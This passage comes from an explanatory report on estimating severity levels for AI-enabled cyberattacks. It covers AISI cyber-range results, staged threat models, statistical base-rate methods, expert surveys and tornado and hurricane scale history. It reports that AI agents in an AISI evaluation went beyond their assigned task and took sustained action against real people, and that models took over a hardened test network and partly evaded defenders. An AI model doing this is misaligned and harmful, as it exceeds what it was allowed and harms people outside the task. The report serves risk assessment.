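| Starting position | Inside the network | Access to internal systems, but no login credentials |
| Best result | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

A setup error in Zero Energy started the models with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so their success is weak evidence that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

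Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services for managing logins, and its software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. However, the models might have done better with a larger budget, better software around them or a human helper. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

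The missing security team is probably the most important difference. Teams can respond very differently, as CISA's testers showed when they attacked two American infrastructure organisations in the same way. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation took affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The testers still took control of the main Windows network at both, so a quick response does not guarantee that an attack fails.

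GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median was 15.4 hours. A security team that reacted within 20 minutes would have many chances to interrupt an attack that long if it noticed the attack, but a team that ignored every alert would offer little protection. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he did not think the results showed that a model could evade a capable security team.

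### Breaking a top-level attack into stages

Threat modelling means working out how an attacker could cause a particular harm. One way to do this is to divide the attack into stages and look for evidence about each. The invented $30 billion payments attack has roughly five stages. The grades below apply to early December 2026.

| Stage | Evidence about AI systems | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a payments company | AI-assisted attackers have broken into real organisations, often through known weaknesses | Seen in the wild |
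| Take control of a hardened internal network | Both Astra models did this on Zero Energy | Shown in tests |
| Evade or outpace a capable security team | Partial success on separate evasion exercises | Unsupported |
| Stop card payments across the country | No comparable case or test | Unsupported |
| Keep payments down for a week | No comparable case or test | Unsupported |

The first grade is generous, because a payments company may be much better protected than the organisations in the NCSC's reports. The third could be too harsh, since GTG-1002 did get into real government systems. But people intervened at some points in that campaign, so it doesn't show what an AI system could do alone.

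Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more specific reason for doubt about the third stage. On separate exercises, Astra averaged 100% both for attacking simulated networks and for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it averaged 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. An overall average would have shown an improvement and hidden that evasion, a necessary skill, had barely changed.

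The attackers must complete all five stages, so evidence that two consecutive stages are possible doesn't make up for having no evidence for another. As of early December 2026, the evidence supports the claim that an AI system could take over a well-protected network under favourable conditions, but not that it could shut down a country's card payments for a week.

Claims about a "full" attack often leave out the later stages that matter most for severity. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American consultancy Booz Allen, claims that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Its seven stages typically end with control of the network, which is also where Zero Energy ended. The losses that would put the payments attack at level 5 come afterwards and depend on backups, cash supplies and how quickly banks can switch to another system.

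The weakest stage can change if the attackers have another route. A bribed employee could let them in, or they could work so quickly that they don't need to hide. People can also take over the stages that an AI system does badly. Human criminals kept Jaguar Land Rover's factories shut for weeks, so criminals might be able to prolong an outage that an AI system started.

The evidence needed depends on whether a level allows human help. A level defined by damage includes attacks that people and AI systems carry out together, so it needs evidence only that such a joint attack could succeed. Recorded Future's level 5 rules out human oversight, so people cannot be assumed to handle steps that AI systems have not been shown to do. The same tests may therefore support one reserved level but not another.

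Evidence that each stage is possible would not prove that one attacker could complete them all. The evidence might come from different models attacking different kinds of target, and a method that works at one stage can make the next one harder. An AI system that takes over a network by trying thousands of things at once may alert the security team it then has to avoid. AISI did not penalise models for setting off alerts on The Last Ones, so the results provide little evidence about this problem.

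### When a near miss counts as evidence

Precursors can fill some of these gaps because they happen outside the simulation. To interpret a near miss, analysts need to know which stages the attackers completed, what stopped them, and whether the same thing would stop them again.

When an attack does little damage, it is much stronger evidence for a higher level if the attackers chose to stop than if defenders stopped them. Suppose criminals get into a central payments system in two separate attacks, and neither interrupts payments. In the first, staff notice within ten minutes, disconnect the affected machines and switch to a backup. This shows that criminals can get in, but it is mostly evidence that the defences worked. In the second, nobody notices, and the criminals leave after copying some customer data because that was all they wanted. Only their choice prevented an outage, and the next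 group might choose differently.

A defence is also better evidence if it has worked many times. Staff who stop a single attack within ten minutes may have been lucky. A count of stopped attacks is also hard to interpret without knowing how many got through.

The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge whether an unobserved level could be reached. It disrupted some online services, but benefit and pension payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK notes that this was not a completed forensic finding, and that the government had not publicly identified the tools. The payments may have continued because defences protected them, or because the attackers never tried to stop them. Until investigators establish which, the attack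 should not count as evidence for or against the possibility of a payments shutdown.

Tests of AI systems have also produced precursors to an unobserved level. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to give them the same tools as an attacker. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access and added monitoring during tests. It had resumed most evaluations by 1 October, and ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

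This incident is evidence that agents sometimes act against real targets without being instructed to, which is relevant to a severity level that requires an attack with no human direction. It provides much less evidence about severe damage. AISI introduced the new controls after the incident, so they do not show that defences worked at the time.

The Hugging Face break-in is a stronger precursor because the agents got into a real company's systems. Booz Allen treats it as proof that an AI model can complete a whole attack in the real world. That is fair if the attack ends once the agents get into a company's systems, but the incident provides no evidence for the last two stages of the payments attack.

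### Results that would weaken the case

Critics can object that no evidence could disprove an argument of this kind. If no one observes an attack, its supporters can reply that one hasn't happened yet or that it happened in secret. If an attack fails, they can call it a near miss. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge part of this problem when they write that covert activity "will still have falsifiability challenges".

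Supporters can answer the objection by saying in advance which results would make them less confident. A year with no reported AI-assisted attacks is a poor choice, because AI assistance is so hard to detect. Tests of particular stages of an attack are better, and two would be especially useful for the payments attack.

One test would use a cyber range with a capable security team on duty. Testers would run the same models on the same network with and without the team, using large budgets and no safeguards. If the models succeeded in at least 27 of 30 runs without the team and in none of 30 with it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that current models can get past such a team on their own. The runs without the team are necessary because failures alone might mean that the range was too hard or that the models had underperformed.

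The other is a recovery exercise in which banks and card companies would assume that attackers already controlled the central payments system, and would try to restore service on a realistic copy. If the $30 billion loss built up evenly over seven days, each day would cost about $4.3 billion, and a four-day outage would cost about $17 billion, which is level 4 on the invented scale. If the companies repeatedly restored payments within four days, without advance warning of the exercise, the attack would probably not reach level 5 even if the AI system did everything else perfectly.

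The recovery result would probably stay valid longer, because it depends more on backups and staff than on the ability of the latest model. Results about models can go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July 2026, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. If someone had concluded from Sol's failures that AI systems couldn't break into such a network, that conclusion would have been wrong by September.

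Supporters of a reserved level could use the same fact to dismiss any unfavourable result by pointing to the next model. To prevent that, they need to attach a date to their claim. The NCSC did so in November 2026, when it judged AI-powered malware highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. That is a much weaker claim than predicting a national emergency, but it can be shown to be wrong if investigators can recognise AI-powered malware.

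## Estimating the probability of an event with no precedent

The NCSC gave its forecast for 2028 in words, but British government analysts normally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80% to 90%. Ransomware attacks are common, so analysts have a record to work from. They have no such record for an event that has never happened, so they have to infer its probability from something else, such as the time that has passed without a case, the sizes of smaller events, the parts of a possible attack or expert opinion.

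### Ten years without a case

Suppose a level has had no events in ten years, and the probability p of such an event is the same every year and independent of other years. The chance of ten empty years is then (1 − p)¹⁰. If p is 1%, this chance is about 90%, so the empty record would be unsurprising. If p is 50%, the chance is about 0.1%, so the record would be strong evidence that p is lower.

When an event has not occurred in n years, statisticians often report an upper bound on its annual probability p, which is the highest value that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. They solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten years without an event, the upper bound is about 26% a year.

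For long records, p is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The rule gives 30% for ten years, which is a little too high because p isn't small, and 3% for a hundred years, which is nearly exact.

To get a best guess rather than a bound, one can start with a prior, a set of beliefs about p held before seeing the record, and update it. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without the event, it estimates next year's probability as 1/(n + 2), as if the record had included two extra years and the event had happened in one of them. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and its estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), as if the record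 had included one extra year with half an event.

| Empty years | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% (1/12) | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

After ten years, Laplace's estimate is nearly twice the Jeffreys estimate from the same record. Over the following ten years, Laplace's prior implies a 48% chance of at least one event, and the Jeffreys prior implies a 29% chance. The top row shows how little a new scale's own record can rule out. Even a long record doesn't help much with very rare events, because bringing the upper bound down to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without an event.

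All of these figures assume that p stays constant, which seems unlikely when attackers' tools are improving. If p instead started at 0.05% and doubled every year, it would reach 25.6% in the tenth year, and there would still be a 57% chance of ten years without an event. But in the eleventh year p would be 51%, about twice the upper bound that the constant-rate formula gives.

The formula fails here because an empty record limits only the total risk over the whole period. At 95% confidence, the expected number of events over the ten years is at most about 3, but nearly all of that could come from the last year.

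One remedy is to count only the years that resemble the present. If attackers' tools have changed so much that only the last two years are comparable, the upper bound rises to 78%. The correction could also lower the bound, since defenders improve too and the early years may have been more dangerous. If investigators would recognise only half of the events that belong in the level, the ten-year bound doubles to 52%.

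### Extrapolating from smaller losses

A count of events above the threshold is zero both for a year with no losses and for a year in which an attack came close. The sizes of smaller events provide more information, and they are often modeled with a power law. Among events with losses above some minimum m, the share with losses greater than x is (m/x)^α. The exponent α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. Doubling x halves the number of events above it if α is 1 and cuts the number to a quarter if α is 2.

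The Cyber Monitoring Centre graded two UK attacks in 2025, and each cost more than £100 million. Its top category starts at £5 billion, which is 50 times £100 million. If two such attacks a year is typical and losses follow a power law with exponent α, the expected number above £5 billion is 2 × 50^(−α) a year. With α at 1, that is 2/50 a year, or one every 25 years on average.

The last column below includes the uncertainty in "two a year", which is a rough estimate from a single year. If events occur independently at a constant average rate, a count of two in one year is compatible with a true rate of 0.24 to 7.2 a year, at 95% confidence.

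| Exponent α | Share of £100 million events that pass £5 billion | Average gap at two a year | Average gap at 7.2 to 0.24 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5% | 8 years | 2 to 64 years |
| 1 | 2% | 25 years | 7 to 206 years |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 177 years | 49 to 1,460 years |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They use only the loss condition, but a Category 5 event must also affect more than 136,000 organisations. Events that meet both conditions cannot be more common than events that meet the loss condition, so even if the loss figures were right, they would give only an upper limit on the frequency of Category 5 events.

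Two losses are also far too few to estimate the exponent reliably. The standard formula divides the number of events by the sum of ln(loss/m), where m is the minimum loss counted, here £100 million. With losses of £355 million for the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op combined (the middle of the estimated range) and £1.9 billion for Jaguar Land Rover, the estimate is 2/(1.27 + 2.94), or about 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.3.

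Studies with more data agree that the tail is heavy but disagree on its shape. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of people whose personal data a breach exposed followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a log-normal distribution described the sizes of US data breaches well. A log-normal can look much like a power law over the range of past events, but its tail eventually falls faster, as if the exponent kept rising. The choice between the two curves therefore matters most for events larger than any in the data.

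Both studies counted exposed records, which are a poor guide to cost, as the MOVEit attack showed. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) used actual costs and modelled extreme losses separately from everyday ones. A curve that fits everyday losses well may therefore be wrong about the extreme losses that matter for a top severity level.

If the exponent is 1 or less, the power law implies an infinite average loss. Real losses can't exceed what there is to lose, so the power law must stop holding at some size. It may hold up to £5 billion, which is only 2.6 times the Jaguar Land Rover loss, but extrapolating to £500 billion would be much less safe.

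Extrapolation also assumes that the largest events have much the same causes as smaller ones. The 2025 losses came from attacks on particular companies, while a Category 5 would probably require the failure of something that thousands of companies share. If AI systems make a new kind of attack possible, past losses may include no examples of it, even small ones.

### Multiplying the parts of an attack

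A risk model doesn't need past cases of the whole event, because it starts from estimates of the parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for the research organisation SaferAI. Each calculates an expected annual loss:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

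Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected loss. For example, if 100 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected loss is $40 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 50%, the loss rises by a factor of 1.5⁴, to just over $200 million.

The model estimates the chance of success by dividing the attack into required steps and multiplying together the probability of each step given success at the previous one. If the attacker can try two methods for the same step, the model combines their probabilities as P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). For example, two independent methods with success rates of 30% and 40% give a 58% chance of completing the step.

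The attackers in the nine scenarios range from an amateur fraudster to a leading state's espionage unit. In the most destructive scenario, state-backed attackers cut off electricity to about a million customers and cause billions of dollars in losses. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first used incident reports and other published data to estimate the factors, assuming attackers get no real benefit from AI. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each set of estimates.

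The next step was to connect the factors to the ability of AI models, using tasks from two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and BountyBench, ranked by difficulty. For a given task, an expert estimated what each factor would become if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. The method can therefore produce estimates for systems that nobody has built yet.

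Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because even that required each expert to make about 50 estimates. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers as a group and revised them individually.

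Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios by playing five invented cybersecurity experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce one distribution for the annual loss.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems from about October 2025 raised the expected loss. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the fall was also partly an artefact, because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which removed some extreme values and lowered the average.

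The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten. This makes the results for the other eight scenarios hard to trust, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

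The method has a more basic problem with reserved levels. If a kind of attack has never happened, the original numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any increase gives zero. Someone has to invent a starting value, and the estimate depends directly on it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a wholly new kind of attack would need a different approach.

An expected loss also doesn't give the probability of reaching a severity level. The $40 million a year in the example could come from twenty $2 million attacks every year or one $40 billion attack every thousand years. Only the second would reach level 5 on the invented scale in the first section. Murray and colleagues think that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and suggest modelling the tail separately, which would require a choice much like that of α.

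### Updating a judgement with a Bayesian network

Murray and colleagues built each of their models as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others. Each variable has a set of possible states, and the probability of each state depends on the states of the variables that influence it. When new evidence changes one variable, the network recalculates the rest.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using these networks to judge whether AI has crossed a risk threshold. They reviewed AI developers' cyber thresholds and found that most were yes-or-no criteria with no explicit probabilities. They would make the threshold a variable with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and each new test or incident would shift the probabilities of those states.

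A single update shows how this works. Suppose analysts give the "intolerable" state a 10% probability, and then an AI model passes a difficult test. They think a pass has an 80% chance if the risk is intolerable and a 20% chance if it isn't. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

If the analysts had thought a pass was 60% likely even when the risk was tolerable, the same result would have raised the probability only to 13%. The analysts have to estimate those two conditional probabilities for a state of the world that nobody has observed, and their estimates determine how much the test result changes the probability.

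Overlapping evidence can also inflate a network's estimate. If the model passes a second test with the same probabilities and the network treats the tests as independent, the estimate rises to 64%. But if the second test measures the same skill in a slightly different way, it adds almost no evidence, and the estimate should stay close to 31%. AI developers publish many similar test results, so this mistake would be easy to make.

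Networks can combine opinion with data by treating the opinion as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of attacks of a certain kind will succeed, and is confident enough for the estimate to count as ten attacks, three of them successful. If investigators then observe 20 real attacks and two succeed, the combined estimate is 5/30, or 17%. Laplace's rule works the same way, with two imaginary years instead of ten attacks.

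Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with a sample network for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get access or information. Factors in the network, such as the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters, affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. They also collect evidence that could supply the probabilities. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same rate as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same research found that an AI model detected about 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

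The paper is a plan for estimating the probability that a threshold has been crossed. It gives no such probability itself, and no panel of experts filled in its network. Phishing is also a favourable example, because it happens constantly and researchers can run experiments on it. A network for a national emergency would have well-measured variables near the beginning and guesses near the end.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a finished network's structure matches what investigators know about real attacks and whether the network covers all the important routes to the threshold. They also suggest checking whether its results agree with other measures of risk and whether it can predict new incidents from earlier evidence alone. They add that society must decide how much risk is intolerable, because this cannot be calculated.

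### What 272 experts assigned to the top level

In their 2026 survey of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly for the probability of each severity level. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

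Each expert rated only the risks in their own field. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published the full definitions of the five levels. They cover ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
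| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

The financial threshold for level 5 was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test showed that some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. At the lower threshold, experts would have been estimating the probability of something that had already happened for those risks.

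The experts' average probability of a level 5 outcome from weapons and cyberattacks was 21% if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and 12% if they added practical, cost-effective ones. Of the 24 risks, 18 had an average of at least 10% without new safeguards, and all 24 had an average of at least 5% with them.

The 21% covers every kind of level 5 harm, not only a million deaths. Experts were told to use the most severe level that any kind of harm would reach, so a $100 billion loss with no deaths would count as level 5, as would a total surveillance state. The category also includes biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so the 21% is not the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack. A figure for the top level of a cyber scale would require a narrower question.

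An average also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. A panel averages 21% if everyone answers 21%, or if a fifth of the members answer 97% and the rest answer 2%. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The true probability could easily lie outside this interval if most experts share the same mistake.

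The experts may well share a bias. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and people who choose to work on a danger are probably more worried about it than most. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although their definition of catastrophe was stricter. The experts knew enough to compare 24 risks, but not necessarily enough to put accurate probabilities on them.

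### Checking forecasts of an event that hasn't happened

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a single unprecedented event provides only one. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 21% chance over five years, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. The first expert gave that result a 79% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.25. It would take 14 five-year periods without a catastrophe, or 70 years, for the evidence to favour the second by a factor of 20.

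A quicker check is to test the same people on questions from their field whose answers the organisers know but they don't. Cooke's method, a common procedure for expert surveys, does this and gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and informative. For a reserved cyber level, the questions could cover past losses, how long companies took to recover, or the results of unpublished tests. Good answers would show that an expert understands the field and knows the limits of that understanding, but not necessarily that the expert can judge an event so much larger.

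Experts can also forecast smaller events, which can be checked sooner. An expert who gives a high probability to a £5 billion loss should usually expect more £1 billion losses too, and a few years would show whether those are happening. This works less well for experts who expect the risk to jump suddenly, because a few years without such losses wouldn't contradict their forecast. In the electricity scenario, for example, Murray and colleagues' simulated experts estimated that AI systems of late 2025 could not help much with sophisticated attacks, but that a system able to solve every task in the exercises probably could.

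The survey's estimates can also be checked by adding up the average probabilities for its 24 risks. If the averages are right and no new safeguards arrive, the sum is the expected number of risks that will produce a level 5 outcome by September 2030. Eighteen risks are at 10% or more and the other six are at 5% or more, so the expected number is at least 2.1, whether or not the risks are connected. If none has produced such an outcome by then, that will be evidence against the experts' estimates, but not decisive evidence, because connected risks tend to materialise together or not at all.

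For the same reason, it would be wrong to treat the 18 risks as independent and conclude that there is an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't estimate this joint probability.

Experts can agree with one another and still be poorly calibrated. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. A high correlation shows that an expert is consistent with the group, but the group itself can be wrong.

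### Whether the numbers give false precision

Critics can object that a figure such as 21% looks like a measurement but is an average of guesses. People will quote it without its definition, compare it with properly measured risks and build policies around small differences. On this view, a phrase like "possible but unprecedented" is more honest because nobody can mistake it for a measurement.

The survey partly supports the critics. Its most quotable result is that 18 of 24 risks reached 10%, but Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference point and concede that small changes to the level definitions could move individual risks above or below it.

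Jackson and colleagues reply that a range of probabilities avoids the false confidence of a single number, but a range can also convey false confidence if it is too narrow. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, perhaps because one AI model was playing all of them. Their range was narrower as a result, but no more accurate.

Calculating the probability of a loss, rather than only calling it "possible", shows which assumption affects the answer most. In the £5 billion example, raising the exponent from 0.7 to 1.5 lowers the estimate 23-fold, and varying the number of events across its plausible range changes it 30-fold, so the two assumptions matter about equally. If researchers had ten years of data with 20 events, the plausible range for the number of events would shrink to a factor of 2.5, and the exponent would become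 the main source of uncertainty.

Modeling factors separately doesn't always show which assumption to investigate first. When Murray and colleagues measured how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty in their models, all contributed similarly. The survey asked experts only for overall probabilities, so readers can look at their written reasons but can't change one assumption and see how that affects the 21%. Any range also leaves out attacks that the modelers didn't think of.

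The spread of estimates matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose a precaution would save £2.5 billion if a £5 billion loss occurred. If it costs £1 million a year, it is worth buying whenever the annual probability is above 0.04%, or one event in 2,500 years. Every estimate in the power-law table is above that threshold, including the most optimistic, one event in 1,460 years, so the precaution is worth buying on any of them. If it costs £100 million a year, the break-even point is one event in 25 years, which is in the middle of the table, and the decision depends on numbers that nobody yet knows.

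## Whether to keep an unused level: tornado, hurricane, asteroid and nuclear scales

The two UK attacks graded in 2025 are consistent with a £5 billion loss anywhere from every two years to every 1,460 years, depending on the assumptions. Designers still have to decide whether their scale should include a level for such a loss.

The best argument for including an unused level is that people can agree on its meaning before anyone has a stake in it. During an attack, ministers may want to play down its severity, and insurers may want a definition that spares them from paying. A level with a fixed meaning can also trigger plans, as the top British level does by putting ministers in charge. And an unused level leaves room above the worst known case, so the scale takes longer to saturate.

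Opponents reply that nobody can calibrate a level without cases, because nobody can check whether the threshold is sensible or whether different people would apply it the same way. They also worry that an empty level makes the ones below it look mild. The Jaguar Land Rover attack, the most expensive cyber incident in British history, was graded only Category 3. Finally, the level may never be used. This objection is weak by itself, since an extra row in a table costs almost nothing, but plans and exercises built around the level do cost money.

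Hazard scales for tornadoes, hurricanes, asteroids and nuclear accidents have been used much longer than most cyber scales, and their designers made different choices about whether to keep an unused top level.

### Seven tornado levels without usable criteria

Ted Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, gave his tornado scale seven levels that he had no practical way to use. Fujita (1971), in *Proposed Characterization of Tornadoes and Hurricanes by Area and Intensity*, wanted to connect the Beaufort scale, which covers ordinary winds, with the speed of sound. He set F1 equal to Beaufort 12, where hurricane-force winds begin, and F12 equal to Mach 1. This formula for wind speed in miles per hour joins the two:

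V = 14.1 × (F + 2)^1.5

Fujita's scale starts F5 at 261 mph, F6 at 319 mph and F12 at about 739 mph. F6 to F12 mainly completed the curve, and Fujita presumed that such winds were extremely rare. But they weren't absurd by the standards of 1971. He cited engineering estimates of up to 350 mph for the winds behind most tornado damage in the American Midwest, and 350 mph would be an F6.

Surveyors almost never have a wind measurement from inside a tornado, so they estimate the wind from the damage. Fujita wrote a separate damage description for each level from F0 to F5. At F5, whole houses leave their foundations and objects the size of cars fly through the air. F6 to F12 have exact wind speeds but share a single damage entry, "inconceivable damage", which mentions flying cars, water heaters and storage tanks. These levels are therefore only placeholders for anyone rating damage. A surveyor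 who found a car in a field, for example, would have no way to choose between F5 and F6.

Fujita provisionally rated the tornado that hit Xenia, Ohio, in 1974 as an F6, but its final rating was F5. According to the National Severe Storms Laboratory, a US government research centre, he thought even a structural engineer couldn't tell F6 damage from F5 damage.

The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale replaced his version in the US in February 2007 and stops at EF5. Its designers, in Texas Tech University's *A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale* (2006), list 28 kinds of building, structure and tree, and divide the possible damage to each into stages. Six experts estimated the wind needed for every stage. These are four of the ten stages for a house:

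| Stage | Damage | Expected wind | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Large parts of the roof gone, most walls standing | 122 mph | 104 to 142 mph |
| 8 | Most walls down, except around small interior rooms | 152 mph | 127 to 178 mph |
| 9 | All walls down | 170 mph | 142 to 198 mph |
| 10 | House destroyed, foundation slab swept clean | 200 mph | 165 to 220 mph |

There is no stage 11 because nothing is left to damage after stage 10. Winds of 230 mph and 320 mph would both leave a bare slab. According to the Storm Prediction Center's *The Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF Scale)*, engineers say many homes are rated for winds of up to 100 mph, so it is unclear how the remains of one could reveal a wind of more than 200 mph.

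The designers converted the old wind speeds to new ones with a straight line fitted to expert ratings, which turned F5 into a range of 200 to 234 mph. They dropped the upper limit and defined EF5 as over 200 mph, because nobody had established the maximum wind speed of a tornado. They also hoped an open top would stop the news media from always assuming the worst case. An EF6 added by the same conversion would have started at about 235 mph, above the highest speed the experts associated with any damage to a house.

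### Twelve years without an EF5

The last row of the table also helps explain why EF5 then went unused for 12 years. A surveyor who finds a normally built house swept off its slab and uses the expected wind speed of 200 mph rates the tornado EF4, which covers 166 to 200 mph. The same damage was typically an F5 on Fujita's scale.

No American tornado was rated EF5 between Moore, Oklahoma, in May 2013 and Enderlin, North Dakota, in June 2025. *Where Have the EF5s Gone?* (Lyza, Brooks and Krocak, 2025) investigated this gap before it ended. According to FOX Weather's *Absence of EF-5 tornadoes may be because of damage assessments*, the paper estimated a 56% chance of at least one F5 or EF5 in a calendar year, based on the record from 1880 to 2013. If that chance had stayed the same and the years were independent, the probability of ten years in a row without one would be 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.03%.

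Lyza and colleagues found more than a dozen tornadoes since 2011 that surveyors could have rated EF5 if they had used other damage indicators. Counting all of them as EF5s brings the yearly chance of an EF5 to 55.6%, almost the same as before the gap. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?* concludes that natural causes are highly unlikely to explain the gap and points instead to how surveyors rate swept-away houses. The level went unused because the scale's designers moved a boundary, even though one of their stated aims was to preserve the historical record.

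The Enderlin tornado's EF5 rating was based on evidence outside the scale's 28 indicators. Surveyors first rated the tornado lower, but it had also derailed a train, so engineers calculated the wind needed to tip fully loaded grain cars and throw an empty tanker car about 145 metres. In October 2025, the National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) put the wind speed at more than 210 mph. Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* credits a new technique developed by the university's researchers.

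A better measuring method can therefore make a level usable again. This gives some support for keeping a level that nobody can currently identify, although the evidence here depended on a train being in the right place. *Here’s how we find out how strong tornadoes were* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that a committee is revising the EF scale, which still ran from EF0 to EF5 as of June 2026.

### A sixth hurricane category

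Hurricane forecasters can measure or estimate a storm's wind while it is happening, so they don't have this problem. The top level of their Saffir-Simpson scale, Category 5, also has no upper limit. It begins at 157 mph and includes both Hurricane Ian, which reached 160 mph in 2022, and Hurricane Patricia, which reached 215 mph in 2015. The force of wind on a building rises roughly with the square of the wind speed, so Patricia's winds pushed about 1.8 times as hard as Ian's.

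*The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir-Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Kossin and Wehner, 2024) argues that the lack of an upper limit on Category 5 matters more as the climate warms and the strongest storms get stronger. The paper introduces a hypothetical Category 6 for winds above 192 mph (309 km/h). Of the 197 storms that reached Category 5 between 1980 and 2021, five would have qualified: Haiyan, Patricia, Meranti, Goni and Surigae. All five occurred in 2013 or later.

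Category 6 would therefore not be a reserved level. Five storms would already qualify for it, and forecasters could check the threshold against them. The argument for adding it is that the current scale saturates at Category 5, which is a much stronger argument than the one for F6.

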